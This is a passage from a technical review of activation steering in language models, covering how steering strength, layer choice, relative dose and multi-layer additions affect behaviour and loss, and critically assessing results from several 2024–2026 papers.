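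The probability of a different concept approaches zero as α goes to plus or minus infinity if the concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M. The paper's text describes this limit as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula and proof give zero.

### Very large strengths

In the simplified model, a large α puts all the probability on the tokens with the highest M. A transformer behaves differently because it normalises. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that its logits approach

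W_U N(v) as α → ∞, and W_U N(−v) as α → −∞

The proof relies on normalisation keeping R(α) bounded. As α grows, R(α) becomes negligible next to αv in the last state, and the final normalisation removes the factor α. The next-token distribution therefore approaches one that doesn't depend on the prompt. The result requires adding a nonzero vector at every position, and with LayerNorm the entries of v must not all be equal.

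This limit is the logit lens applied to the steering vector, so one can compute it from v and the unembedding without running the model. In the toy model, the steering vector (1, 0) gives the limiting distribution 0.673, 0.164, 0.164 from any starting state.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested the predictions on models from 9 million to 8 billion parameters: a one-layer GPT they trained, three sizes of GPT-2, and models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, maths and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing it. The contrasting texts either expressed the opposite or came from the steered model, given an empty prompt. The researchers averaged the states over all tokens of each text, took the mean difference between the two sets of texts, and added it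 at every position of the prompt.

Of the eight tokens that were most likely at steering strength α = 200, most rose in probability and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. With the vector for joy, the most likely tokens at α = 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and with the vector for maths, they included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". When early layers were steered, the most likely tokens were often unrelated to the concept. The theory also predicts that the most likely tokens at high α are those with the highest M. This held at the last layer but not generally at intermediate ones, as would be expected if the blocks in between change the vector's effect, which the simplified model leaves out.

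The evidence for the S-shaped curve is weaker. Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present in 32 sampled completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength. The paper reports that the prediction held more often than not. Curves for joy were cleaner than those for lying, early layers gave erratic results, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. In some cases punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

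Part of the mismatch came from the judge, which counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. This made some curves for evil in Gemma 3 1B rise, dip and rise again. A stricter prompt with counterexamples removed most of the early rise. The original prompt accepted any related word, even in nonsense, so these curves are weak evidence of the text's quality.

In every model tested, the loss on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths, as predicted. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, also fell as steering toward evil grew stronger.

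### Whether steering always makes a model worse

For small α, the theory predicts that the loss rises by

½ α² × (the variance of M under each context's next-token distribution, averaged over contexts)

There is no term proportional to α, so the loss rises in both directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that "steering necessarily degrades global performance".

The formula is the small-δ approximation for the KL divergence, averaged over contexts, because the model's distribution p is by assumption also the distribution of the data. Expected loss on data drawn from p is lowest when the model predicts p, so any change to its predictions raises the loss. This follows from the perfect-training assumption and would hold for a random vector too.

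Suppose instead that the data follow a different distribution q. Writing s for u·v, the change in loss is

log E_p[exp(αs)] − α E_q[s]

and its slope at α = 0 is E_p[s] − E_q[s]. If the tokens that v favours are more common in the data than in the model's predictions, the slope is negative and a small positive α lowers the loss.

In the toy model, "yes" has probability 0.245 before steering. If the correct answer were "yes" half the time, adding (α, 0) without normalisation would lower the loss by up to 0.151. This maximum occurs at α ≈ 1.13, where the steered probability reaches 0.5. Above α ≈ 2.25, the loss would be higher than without the vector.

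The claim is a good guide for a base model tested on text like its training data, because p and q nearly agree there. It doesn't extend to tasks where the model is miscalibrated or makes systematic mistakes. Lu and colleagues' maths vector more than doubled the share of attempts completed correctly, which is hard to call degradation even if the result is somewhat overstated. Even on web text, a model tuned for chat no longer matches the data exactly, so the bottom of its U may not be at zero.

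### Steering as a shift in belief

A constant added to log-odds has a familiar reading in Bayesian statistics, where the log-odds of a hypothesis are its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples in a prompt act as evidence for a concept and that steering changes its prior. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the concept is

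aα + b + γN^(1−κ)

where N is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the starting point and a, γ and κ are fitted constants. The exponent means that each further example counts for less than the one before.

The invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5 illustrate how the two terms trade off. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero at 16 examples, since √16 = 4. With α = 2, they reach zero at 4 examples.

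They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The prompts contained up to 128 example answers in character, followed by a new statement to accept or reject. They fitted the four constants for each persona, then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the persona's answers to become more likely than not (correlation 0.97). Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, but steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as phi-4-mini.

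The direct path alone could not produce this pattern, because it always favours the same one of the two answers, while the answer in character is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half. Later blocks must convert the vector into "Yes" on some statements and "No" on others. Surprisingly, the total is still a constant shift.

The formula worked only for α between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Far beyond those ranges, the probability of an answer in character went to 0.5, even with long prompts full of examples. A fixed preference for "Yes" or "No", regardless of the prompt, would also give 0.5, because each answer is in character for exactly half the statements.

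The concept of "belief" may not add anything to the arithmetic. Any influence that adds a constant to the log-odds would fit equally well, and Bigelow and colleagues call this constant a prior because it doesn't depend on the input. They also fitted averages over 100 random prompts for each setting, and an average can shift smoothly even if individual prompts respond in opposite directions.

### The same vector on different prompts

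The same steering vector can push a model toward the intended answer on some prompts and away from it on others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personas. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that fits the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to this difference as a function of strength. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, but in several of the sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope.

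Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some sets, the vector worked much better when the fitting answer was "A" than when it was "B", or better for "Yes" than for "No", and the favoured answer varied between sets. The researchers had balanced the letters when building the vectors. A leftover push toward one letter, for example through the direct path, could still produce this pattern, but they did not trace the cause. In other sets, the format explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

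Vectors built from plain prompts usually still worked with a different system prompt or an added instruction, but less well on average. The sets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for measurements that predict which behaviours can be steered reliably. Using 36 sets of questions and Llama 2 7B Chat, he found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the states for each pair of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the states for the two kinds of answer were well separated along v. Both can be measured before steering, so checking them takes little effort.

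Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt. They pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and mostly on the same behaviours. He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. His evidence is correlational, but it fits the fact that the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in agents that act over many steps. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from agents' successful and failed attempts at tasks such as household chores in a text game (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). With Qwen3-8B, one baseline that used a single mean difference for each whole dataset raised success in ALFWorld from 39.6% to 47.0% but cut the WebShop score from 46.3 to 20.7. Their method retrieves the eight most similar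 past tasks and builds a new vector from them.

| Average score on four benchmarks | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| One mean difference for all tasks | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Vector built for each task | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written step-by-step workflows | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Workflows and vector together | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

The vectors in the second and third rows differ both in whether they are fitted to the task and in how they are computed, because the task-specific vectors come from a principal component rather than a mean. A second method with fixed vectors scored within about two points of no steering, so a fixed vector does not always do harm. The last row is more encouraging for steering because the vector improved on the best text-only method in all three models.

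### Target behaviour against usefulness

An added vector can produce the intended behaviour and still ruin the answer. AxBench (2025) therefore includes relevance and fluency in its score, but it tests only single answers about a concept and does not include tasks that the model can pass or fail.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) adds such tasks and compares a written instruction with several steering methods in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

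| Measure (%) | No steering | Instruction in prompt | Mean difference | Classifier direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a format rule | 0.5 | 90.9 | 26.4 | 28.0 |
| Right decision about using a tool | 25.7 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Right decision and successful follow-up | 2.0 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Maths accuracy, steering for correctness | 48.6 | 52.1 | 46.1 | 51.8 |
| Change in length of reasoning, steering for brevity | 0 | −29.6 | −19.3 | −22.8 |
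| Maths accuracy, steering for brevity | 50.6 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 33.8 |

The last two rows show the clearest side effect. Steering shortened the reasoning by about a fifth and lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points, while the written instruction shortened it more and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. In the other two models, steering for brevity reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also shortened the reasoning by at most 3.2%.

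Steering worked worst on format rules in all three models. One of the five rules was to end the answer with "Hope this helps!", and no steering method achieved this even once. This is not very surprising, because a vector that is the same at every token contains no information about when the answer is about to end. Steering the models to write in lowercase, a rule that applies equally to every token, was much easier.

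Better results on the first step also did not always mean better results on the follow-up. With Qwen3-8B, one steering method led to correct decisions about tools slightly more often than the written instruction did (42.0% against 40.5%), but the model completed the follow-up less often (16.3% against 24.5%).

Steering slightly improved accuracy on some maths problems. With the best method for each model, the steered model solved between 2 and 9 more of the 280 held-out problems than the unsteered model. These gains did not reliably carry over to two harder competitions, but they contradict the claim that steering always degrades a model, if that claim is meant to cover tasks like these.

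### Choosing the strength

Most researchers try several values of α and keep the one that works best on a validation set. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead suggest first finding the largest α at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens. They then choose the α below that value at which the concept is most present, without letting the loss rise past a set limit.

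Zhao and colleagues set the strength automatically with a limit on the KL divergence, simplifying a 2024 method by Scalena and colleagues. From a fixed list of candidates they choose

α* = the largest α for which KL(p ‖ p_α) ≤ ε

where p and p_α are the next-token distributions without and with the vector. In their measurements, testing the candidates took about 130 milliseconds.

When the vector acts on the state that the unembedding reads, the variance formula gives an estimate without any search:

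α* ≈ √( 2ε / Var_p(u·v) )

In the toy model without normalisation, with v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, this gives 1.04, compared with the exact answer of 0.97. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, one has to run the remaining blocks for each candidate, because R(α) also affects the output.

The rule allows a large α on prompts where the vector would barely change the prediction and a smaller one where the prediction is sensitive, which a single fixed α cannot do. But the KL divergence counts intended changes and damage alike. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.245 to 0.705 produces a divergence of at least 0.452 by any method, since that is the divergence between the two probabilities of "yes" alone. A limit of 0.1 therefore forbids this change even if nothing else about the output changes. A limit loose enough to allow a strong effect on the target also allows an equally large unrelated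 change. The rule also applies to each token separately, so small changes that each stay under the limit can add up over a long answer.

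## How the effect depends on the layer chosen

Adding the same vector at a different layer changes several things at once. The residual stream usually has a larger norm at later layers, so the vector is relatively smaller there. A later addition also leaves fewer blocks to process the vector and fewer attention layers to carry it to other positions. The stream encodes different information at different depths, from the current token in early layers to the prediction of the next token in late layers.

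In GPT-2 small, a vector added after block 3 can affect the nine later blocks, and it changes 13,824 of the cached key and value numbers for its token. A vector added after block 9 can affect only three blocks and changes 4,608 of those numbers.

Most layer sweeps change the vector as well as the layer, because researchers recompute the vector from each layer's activations. A poor result at layer 2 may therefore mean that adding a vector there has little effect, or only that contrasting prompts produce a poor vector at that layer.

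### Relative dose

The relative dose is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the state it changes:

η = ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖

The size of an added vector relative to the residual stream state depends on the layer, because the state's length varies between layers. A vector of length 10 is 20% of a state of length 50 but 5% of a state of length 200. In GPT-2 XL, a fixed vector is nearly five times smaller relative to the state at layer 41 than at layer 5. If a sweep uses the same α and vectors of the same length at both layers, a weaker effect at layer 41 could be due to the layer's depth or to the vector's smaller relative size.

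The ratio η of the added vector's length to the state's length matters because normalisation removes the state's length but keeps its direction. Adding a vector at right angles to the state turns it by arctan η, which is about 3° for η = 0.05, 11° for η = 0.2 and 45° for η = 1. The 40° plateau that Heimersheim and Mendel found for random directions in GPT-2 small corresponds to an η of about 0.84.

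Researchers make steering strength comparable across layers in different ways. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to α times the length of each state, as Lu and colleagues do, and tests α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) adds the same vector to every state and measures its strength as its length divided by the average length of unsteered states at that layer. Across his steered models, this ratio also predicted harm, measured as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text (rank correlation 0.82).

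The average length of the states can mislead if it includes the first position, where states are often extremely long. If 99 states have length 50 and one has length 5,000, the average is 99.5, so a vector scaled to 20% of the average is about 40% as long as an ordinary state. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) avoids this by using the median.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) measures the dose against a natural difference in activations, the typical difference between states for different chapters of medical concepts. That difference has a length of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it at the layers used. A dose that steered Qwen was only 2% of the natural difference in Gemma, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random vector. A dose of 55% changed 118 answers. Without the comparison to the natural difference, the result at 2%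 would have looked like evidence that Gemma can't be steered.

A vector's length can distort comparisons even at a single layer. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), mean-difference vectors for refusal in Tülu-3-8B ranged in length from 2.8 to 5.9, but the absolute dose needed to change the model's decision was similar for all of them. If the dose had been measured in multiples of each raw vector, the longest vector would have seemed about twice as efficient as the shortest.

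Two layers aren't fully comparable even when the added vector is scaled to the same fraction of the state's length at each. If states have length 50 at an early layer and 200 at a late one, a 20% addition has length 10 at the early layer and 40 at the late one. Both vectors reach the end unchanged along the direct path, so the late addition contributes four times as much there. Adding vectors of equal length removes this difference, but the immediate disturbance is then larger at the early layer, because the vector is larger relative to the state.

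### Do middle layers still work best?

Panickssery and colleagues, often cited as Rimsky et al. (2024), ran a separate sweep for each behaviour to choose the layer, according to *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026). *Persona vectors* also uses the layer that steers most strongly. Other papers follow a rule of thumb. *Steering Awareness*, for example, uses a layer about two thirds of the way up, citing earlier work that found the strongest effect on meaning there.

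Raj repeated the early experiment with the same seven behaviours and four models. He rescaled the vectors within each layer to a common length, tried every layer at α = 1 and α = −1, and then tested nine strengths at the nine layers around the best one. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, instead gave every layer a dose of 0.12 relative to the length of the state. They steered three models that accept text, sound and images toward an emotion, and scored the text with a separate classifier. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, also scaled by the length of the state in a small sweep with a vector that shortens a model's reasoning.

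| Study | Model (number of blocks) | Held equal across layers | Best layers, counted from 0 | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | Llama 2 7B Chat (32) | α | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Raj | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32) | α | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Raj | Mistral 7B Instruct (32) | α | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Raj | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (28) | α | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28) | relative dose | 17–20 | 0.63–0.74 |
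| Wang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal (32) | relative dose | 15 | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues | MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36) | relative dose | 19 | 0.54 |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-8B (36) | relative dose | 22–30, out of 18–30 tested | 0.63–0.86 |

The two Qwen2.5 rows are the most informative. The language part of Qwen2.5-Omni is based on Qwen2.5 and has the same depth and width as the model Raj used. The best layers are almost the same in both studies, even though the tasks, vectors and dose rules differ. At least in this family, unequal doses do not seem to explain why those layers work best.

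In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a vector at the best single layer raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.194, of anger by 0.079 and of sadness by 0.040. The effect was close to zero at layers 0–5 and 25–27. The size of the vector can't easily explain the failure at layers 25–27, because vectors of equal size relative to the residual stream have a larger direct effect on the output when added at late layers. A weaker direct effect may have contributed to the failure at layers 0–5.

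Raj also tested the side effects of steering at an equal relative dose of 0.20. He steered one behaviour and measured the change in the other six, at seven depths in each model. The average change was 0.036 at 42% of the depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Middle layers thus have more influence on behaviours in general, including those the steering did not target.

The advice holds only roughly. The best layers lie anywhere from a third to more than four fifths of the way up, so using the middle layer would miss the best range in the Qwen models. Wang and colleagues call their narrower band, 0.48 to 0.74, an architectural invariant, but three depths chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. MiniCPM's place in the band is also doubtful, because adding the joy vector at four layers of that model had no detectable effect.

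Depth also matters more when the vector has to act on another position. For example, Hahami and colleagues' sentence test worked only when the vector was added at early layers. However, they set the strength in absolute terms, so their later additions were probably also smaller relative to the residual stream.

### Layers where a concept is readable but hard to change

Many researchers choose a layer by training a linear classifier, or probe, at every layer and picking the one where the probe is most accurate. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this method selects layer 27, where probes trained on sound or images transfer best to text. Adding a joy vector there raised the probability of joy by 0.021, while adding a random vector raised it by 0.019.

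Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between reading and steering, but that figure compares one layer with four layers steered together. On the same prompts, steering layer 18 alone had an effect of 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, though its confidence interval just includes zero. Their explanation is that the model's choice of word is already fixed by layer 27. A simpler explanation is that layer 27 is the last block, so no later block can process the added vector, which only produces a fixed shift in the normalised state that the unembedding reads.

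They also propose a formula in which the effect at a layer is proportional both to how far the probe's accuracy exceeds one threshold and to how far the number of remaining layers exceeds another. The formula matches the best layer exactly in Qwen and to within one layer in Phi-4, but misses by nine layers in MiniCPM. They chose both thresholds separately for each model to predict a single number, so the two close matches are weak evidence for the formula.

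Probe accuracy often fails to single out a layer. Jalal-Kamali trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether the model would answer an awkward request or ask for clarification. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. He steered at layer 40, partly because half the network's layers came after it. When he added vectors up to about as long as the residual stream state, the rate of requests for clarification ranged from 0% to 86%, compared with 40% without steering. He tried no other layer, so it is unknown whether layer 76 would have worked as well.

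*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that at layer 15, in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could identify five kinds of facts, but steering with mean differences had no effect. The paper's explanation is that the facts were present in a form that the unembedding could not yet use. The paper also gives a score for how well the output layer could separate a concept. Across five models, this score had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

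Steering can work at layers where the logit lens does not yet rank the target word highly. When Wang and colleagues applied the lens to Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion ranked around ten-thousandth until layer 22 and jumped to the top at layer 23, yet steering worked best at layers 17 to 20. Later blocks can evidently turn a vector into something the output layer can use, at least for emotional tone. Steering facts may be harder because the model has to produce one particular word.

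Steering sometimes works poorly at a layer because of the direction added, not the layer itself. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between that of a classifier that accounts for correlations in the data and the plain mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best for changing it at a fixed level of side effects. The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference. A layer sweep that adds probe weights may therefore underestimate the effect of steering at every layer.

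Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, found that the same steering method can work in one model and fail in others. They attached an image encoder to language models and used the Jacobian lens to derive a direction for "cat". When they added this direction to the part of an image showing a dog, at a relative dose of 0.2, GLM-5.2 scored "cat" above "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests. In three Qwen3 models, no dose changed more than one of 12 answers. The lens also read those models less clearly, so this is not clear evidence that steering can fail when the lens reads a model well.

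It may be better to choose a layer by how closely the differences between contrasting examples align. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that steering, given a suitable strength, is more likely to work well at layers where these differences, measured at the last prompt token, point the same way.

### One trained vector per layer

Training a new vector for each layer can separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the vector's quality. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze the model, added a vector initialized to zero to the output of one layer, and trained only that vector by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Training also set the vector's length, so they did not have to choose how strongly to apply it.

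| Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| One vector, at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| One vector, at any other layer | 35.1–40.1, except 20.9 and 21.1 at layers 23 and 24 | 20.1–24.7 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Most layers did about equally well. Even layer 0 recovered about 70% of the gain from fine-tuning in Qwen, which suggests that the weakness of early layers in other sweeps is partly due to the vectors rather than the layers. The choice of layer might still affect emotional tone differently from maths.

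Some of the gain comes from making the model's choices less random. These scores use sampled answers, and always picking the most probable token instead raises Qwen from 14.3% to 24.8% without any vector. When tokens are picked this way, several single-layer vectors match or beat the full set. For example, the layer 15 vector alone scores 43.9%, compared with 42.6% for all layers together.

The dip at layers 23 and 24 occurred because the first normalisation in layer 25 limited what vectors added at those layers could do. Training a vector just after that normalisation almost eliminated the loss.

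Vectors trained at different layers might score similarly because an early vector turns into the vector trained at a later layer as it passes through the model. To test this, Sinii and colleagues recorded the shift each vector caused at every later layer. In Qwen, the shift from the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, but 0.11 with the one trained at layer 20. Shifts from the same vector also varied more between tokens at later layers, although they still shared a common direction.

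Vectors added at layers 0 to 26 produced similar average shifts at the last layer, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 for every pair. The shifts formed two groups, those from layers 0–17 and those from layers 18–26. The vector added at the last layer produced a different shift, with a similarity of about 0.21 to the others.

No block comes after a vector added at the last layer, so the vector can only make certain tokens more likely. In Qwen, it mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the word was "Step", but the vector helped much less. When the most probable token was chosen each time, accuracy was 21.6% with the vector and 21.5% without it.

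When added one layer earlier, the vector worked mainly through the last block's MLP. In Qwen, adding it after that block lost much of the benefit, while adding it between attention and the MLP kept more than half. Also including it in one attention head's value computation recovered the rest. Attention weights sum to one, so adding the same vector to every value only adds another fixed vector to the head's output, whatever the head attends to. A vector trained directly at the point between attention and the MLP worked just as well.

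The vectors thus improve maths scores in at least two ways, by making a good opening word more likely and by changing what later components compute. The evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker for the earlier layers, because two vectors can differ only in directions that have no effect on later blocks. Sinii and colleagues partly addressed this by training new vectors at right angles to the originals at layers 14 and 15, and neither performed as well as the original.

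### Additions at several layers

If someone adds δ_a after block a and δ_b after a later block b, the last state moves by

δ_a + δ_b + R(δ_a, δ_b)

The direct effects of two additions sum, but the joint response R(δ_a, δ_b) is generally not the sum of the two separate responses. Suppose that in the toy model block 1's write is fixed and block 2 again writes (1, 1 + max(0, h₁ − 1)). Adding (1, 0) either to the embedding or after block 1 produces a tie between "yes" and "no". Adding it at both places moves the last state by (2, 0) along the direct paths, but also changes block 2's write by (0, 1), so the second addition leaves the tie unchanged.

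Vectors from successive layers can also count the same shift repeatedly. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* describes the common practice of computing a mean difference at each layer and adding it there. Let v_k be that difference after block k, and w_k the mean difference in what block k writes. The state is a running sum, so

v_k = v_(k−1) + w_k

Adding v_1 to v_n, each at its own layer, therefore gives direct paths that total

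n v_1 + (n − 1) w_2 + … + w_n

The natural difference v_n contains each of these terms only once. If the blocks also respond to each added vector as they do to the natural contrast, and in proportion to its size, the total shift is n v_n. For example, if v_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1), the natural difference after two layers is v_2 = (1, 1). Adding v_1 at layer 1 and v_2 at layer 2 gives a total shift of (2, 1) if block 2 does not respond to the first addition, and (2, 2) if it does.

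One remedy for this accumulation is to divide α by the number of layers. Another is to compute each later vector with the earlier additions in place. Sinii and colleagues' full set avoids the problem because they trained all the vectors together. Projecting out a fixed direction doesn't accumulate this way, because a second projection removes nothing unless a block has written the direction back.

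Wang and colleagues raised the probability of joy by 0.549 when they added joy vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of Qwen2.5-Omni. This was 3.6 times the effect of adding a vector at layer 18 alone, but each vector had the full relative dose of 0.12, so the total dose was roughly four times as large. They did not report the effect of a dose of about 0.48 at layer 18 alone, which a fair comparison would need.

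For joy, eight of the 12 pairs of layers tested had a larger effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects. This can happen even if the two layers' responses don't interact, because probability is not proportional to log-odds. Raising the log-odds of a 1% outcome by 2 adds about 6 percentage points to its probability, while raising them by 4 adds about 35. For sadness, six of the 12 pairs did worse than the best single layer.

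Adding a vector at several layers can help when later layers erase it. *Stories in Space* (2026) added a happiness direction, taken from a probe, at one layer. The direction faded within a few layers, and the model's behaviour did not change. When the same direction was added over a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

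## What a successful intervention shows about the model's own computation

If adding v changes a model's behaviour, then v can be used to control that behaviour. Researchers often want to draw the stronger conclusion that v is how the model itself represents honesty, refusal or the past tense. That conclusion depends on five premises, each of which needs separate evidence.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
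|---|---|
| v comes from the model's own states | the texts, positions and layer behind v, and a contrast that isolates the behaviour |
| Adding v produces the behaviour | a comparison with unsteered runs on new prompts |
| The effect is specific to v | little effect from equally long random vectors, or from vectors for other behaviours |
| v works at a natural size | an effect when v is only as long as a natural activation change at that site |
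| Later computation uses the changed value | a result that changes correctly when the next step changes |

Most steering papers establish the second premise. The first premise fails for vectors trained by gradient descent, because ordinary prompts may never produce anything like them. It is also weaker than it sounds for vectors computed as mean differences, because they depend on which text and token positions the researcher takes the states from. Ye and colleagues varied this choice.

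The last premise is the hardest to test. Suppose a model keeps a count of 3 and the next instruction is to add 2. Someone edits the state to change the count to 7, and the model answers 9. The edit may have changed the count, or it may only have made "9" more likely. Repeating the edit with the instruction "add 1" distinguishes these explanations, because a model that uses the new count will answer 8.

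### An edit that later computation uses

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, which are named after the mathematical groups that supply their rules and differ in how moves update the hidden bit.

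The edit acts at layer 12, on the token that shows the current hidden bit. It leaves the printed token alone and changes only the hidden state:

h ← h + P( μ(s′) − μ(s) )

Here s is the current state of the task, s′ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped, and μ is the average hidden state for each. P projects the difference onto a 16-dimensional subspace. If the model computes from the edited value, its next hidden bit should match the result of applying the next move to s′.

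On items where s and s′ lead to different next bits, the model followed the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. With equally restricted edits in random subspaces or outside the chosen one, it did so only about 2% of the time and otherwise continued from the original state.

Two further tests checked whether the edit had supplied an answer instead of a state. In the move-swap test, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state but changed the next move. The model's answers changed to match, favouring the correct bit for the actual move over the bit for the other move by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. In the conflicting-continuation test, they copied in a hidden state from another run, where the same task state had led to a different next bit. The model followed the current move on 80% of items in Q8 and 90% in D8, and followed the other run's continuation on the rest.

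A version of Mistral-7B with the same training gave agreement of 0.93 and 0.94. Agreement stayed near chance in models without this training or with training on final answers only, even though a classifier could read the hidden bit perfectly from the edited token in all of them. Being able to read a value from a state is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that value.

The effect also lasted when Qwen wrote its own sequence of states. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edited state 72% of the time in Q8 and 85% in D8. In Q8, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the preference for the edited state. In D8, the best single connection accounted for 24%, and four together accounted for about 69%.

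This edit adds a vector made from a difference of means. The vector is no longer than the natural difference between those means, because projecting a vector never lengthens it. So adding a vector can satisfy all five premises. But the researchers had trained the model to write out this state, so the result is an example of success rather than an estimate of how often ordinary steering vectors succeed.

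### Vectors that work only when they are very large

Shih and colleagues also tried function vectors, which sum the average outputs of selected attention heads. In Q8, a function vector produced the target next bit on 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the edit above. But it was 2.19 times as long as the edit, had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with it, and lay mostly outside the 16-dimensional subspace. Later layers could still have converted the function vector into the same representation as the edit.

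The next experiments used two ordinary language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten examples, and a shuffled version paired the same inputs with the wrong outputs. The natural activation change is the difference between the two prompts' states at the last token.

All interventions started from the shuffled prompt. The score is the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, scaled so that 1 is the gain from copying in the correct prompt's last-token state after every remaining block. This copying gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts for each model. Since it includes the last block, it exactly reproduces the correct prompt's logits for the first answer token.

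| Change at the last prompt token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's state, all remaining blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's state, one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
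| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect. Transplanting the model's own state from the correct prompt at one block also had almost no effect. Steering can therefore succeed without recreating the state that the model would normally reach at that site.

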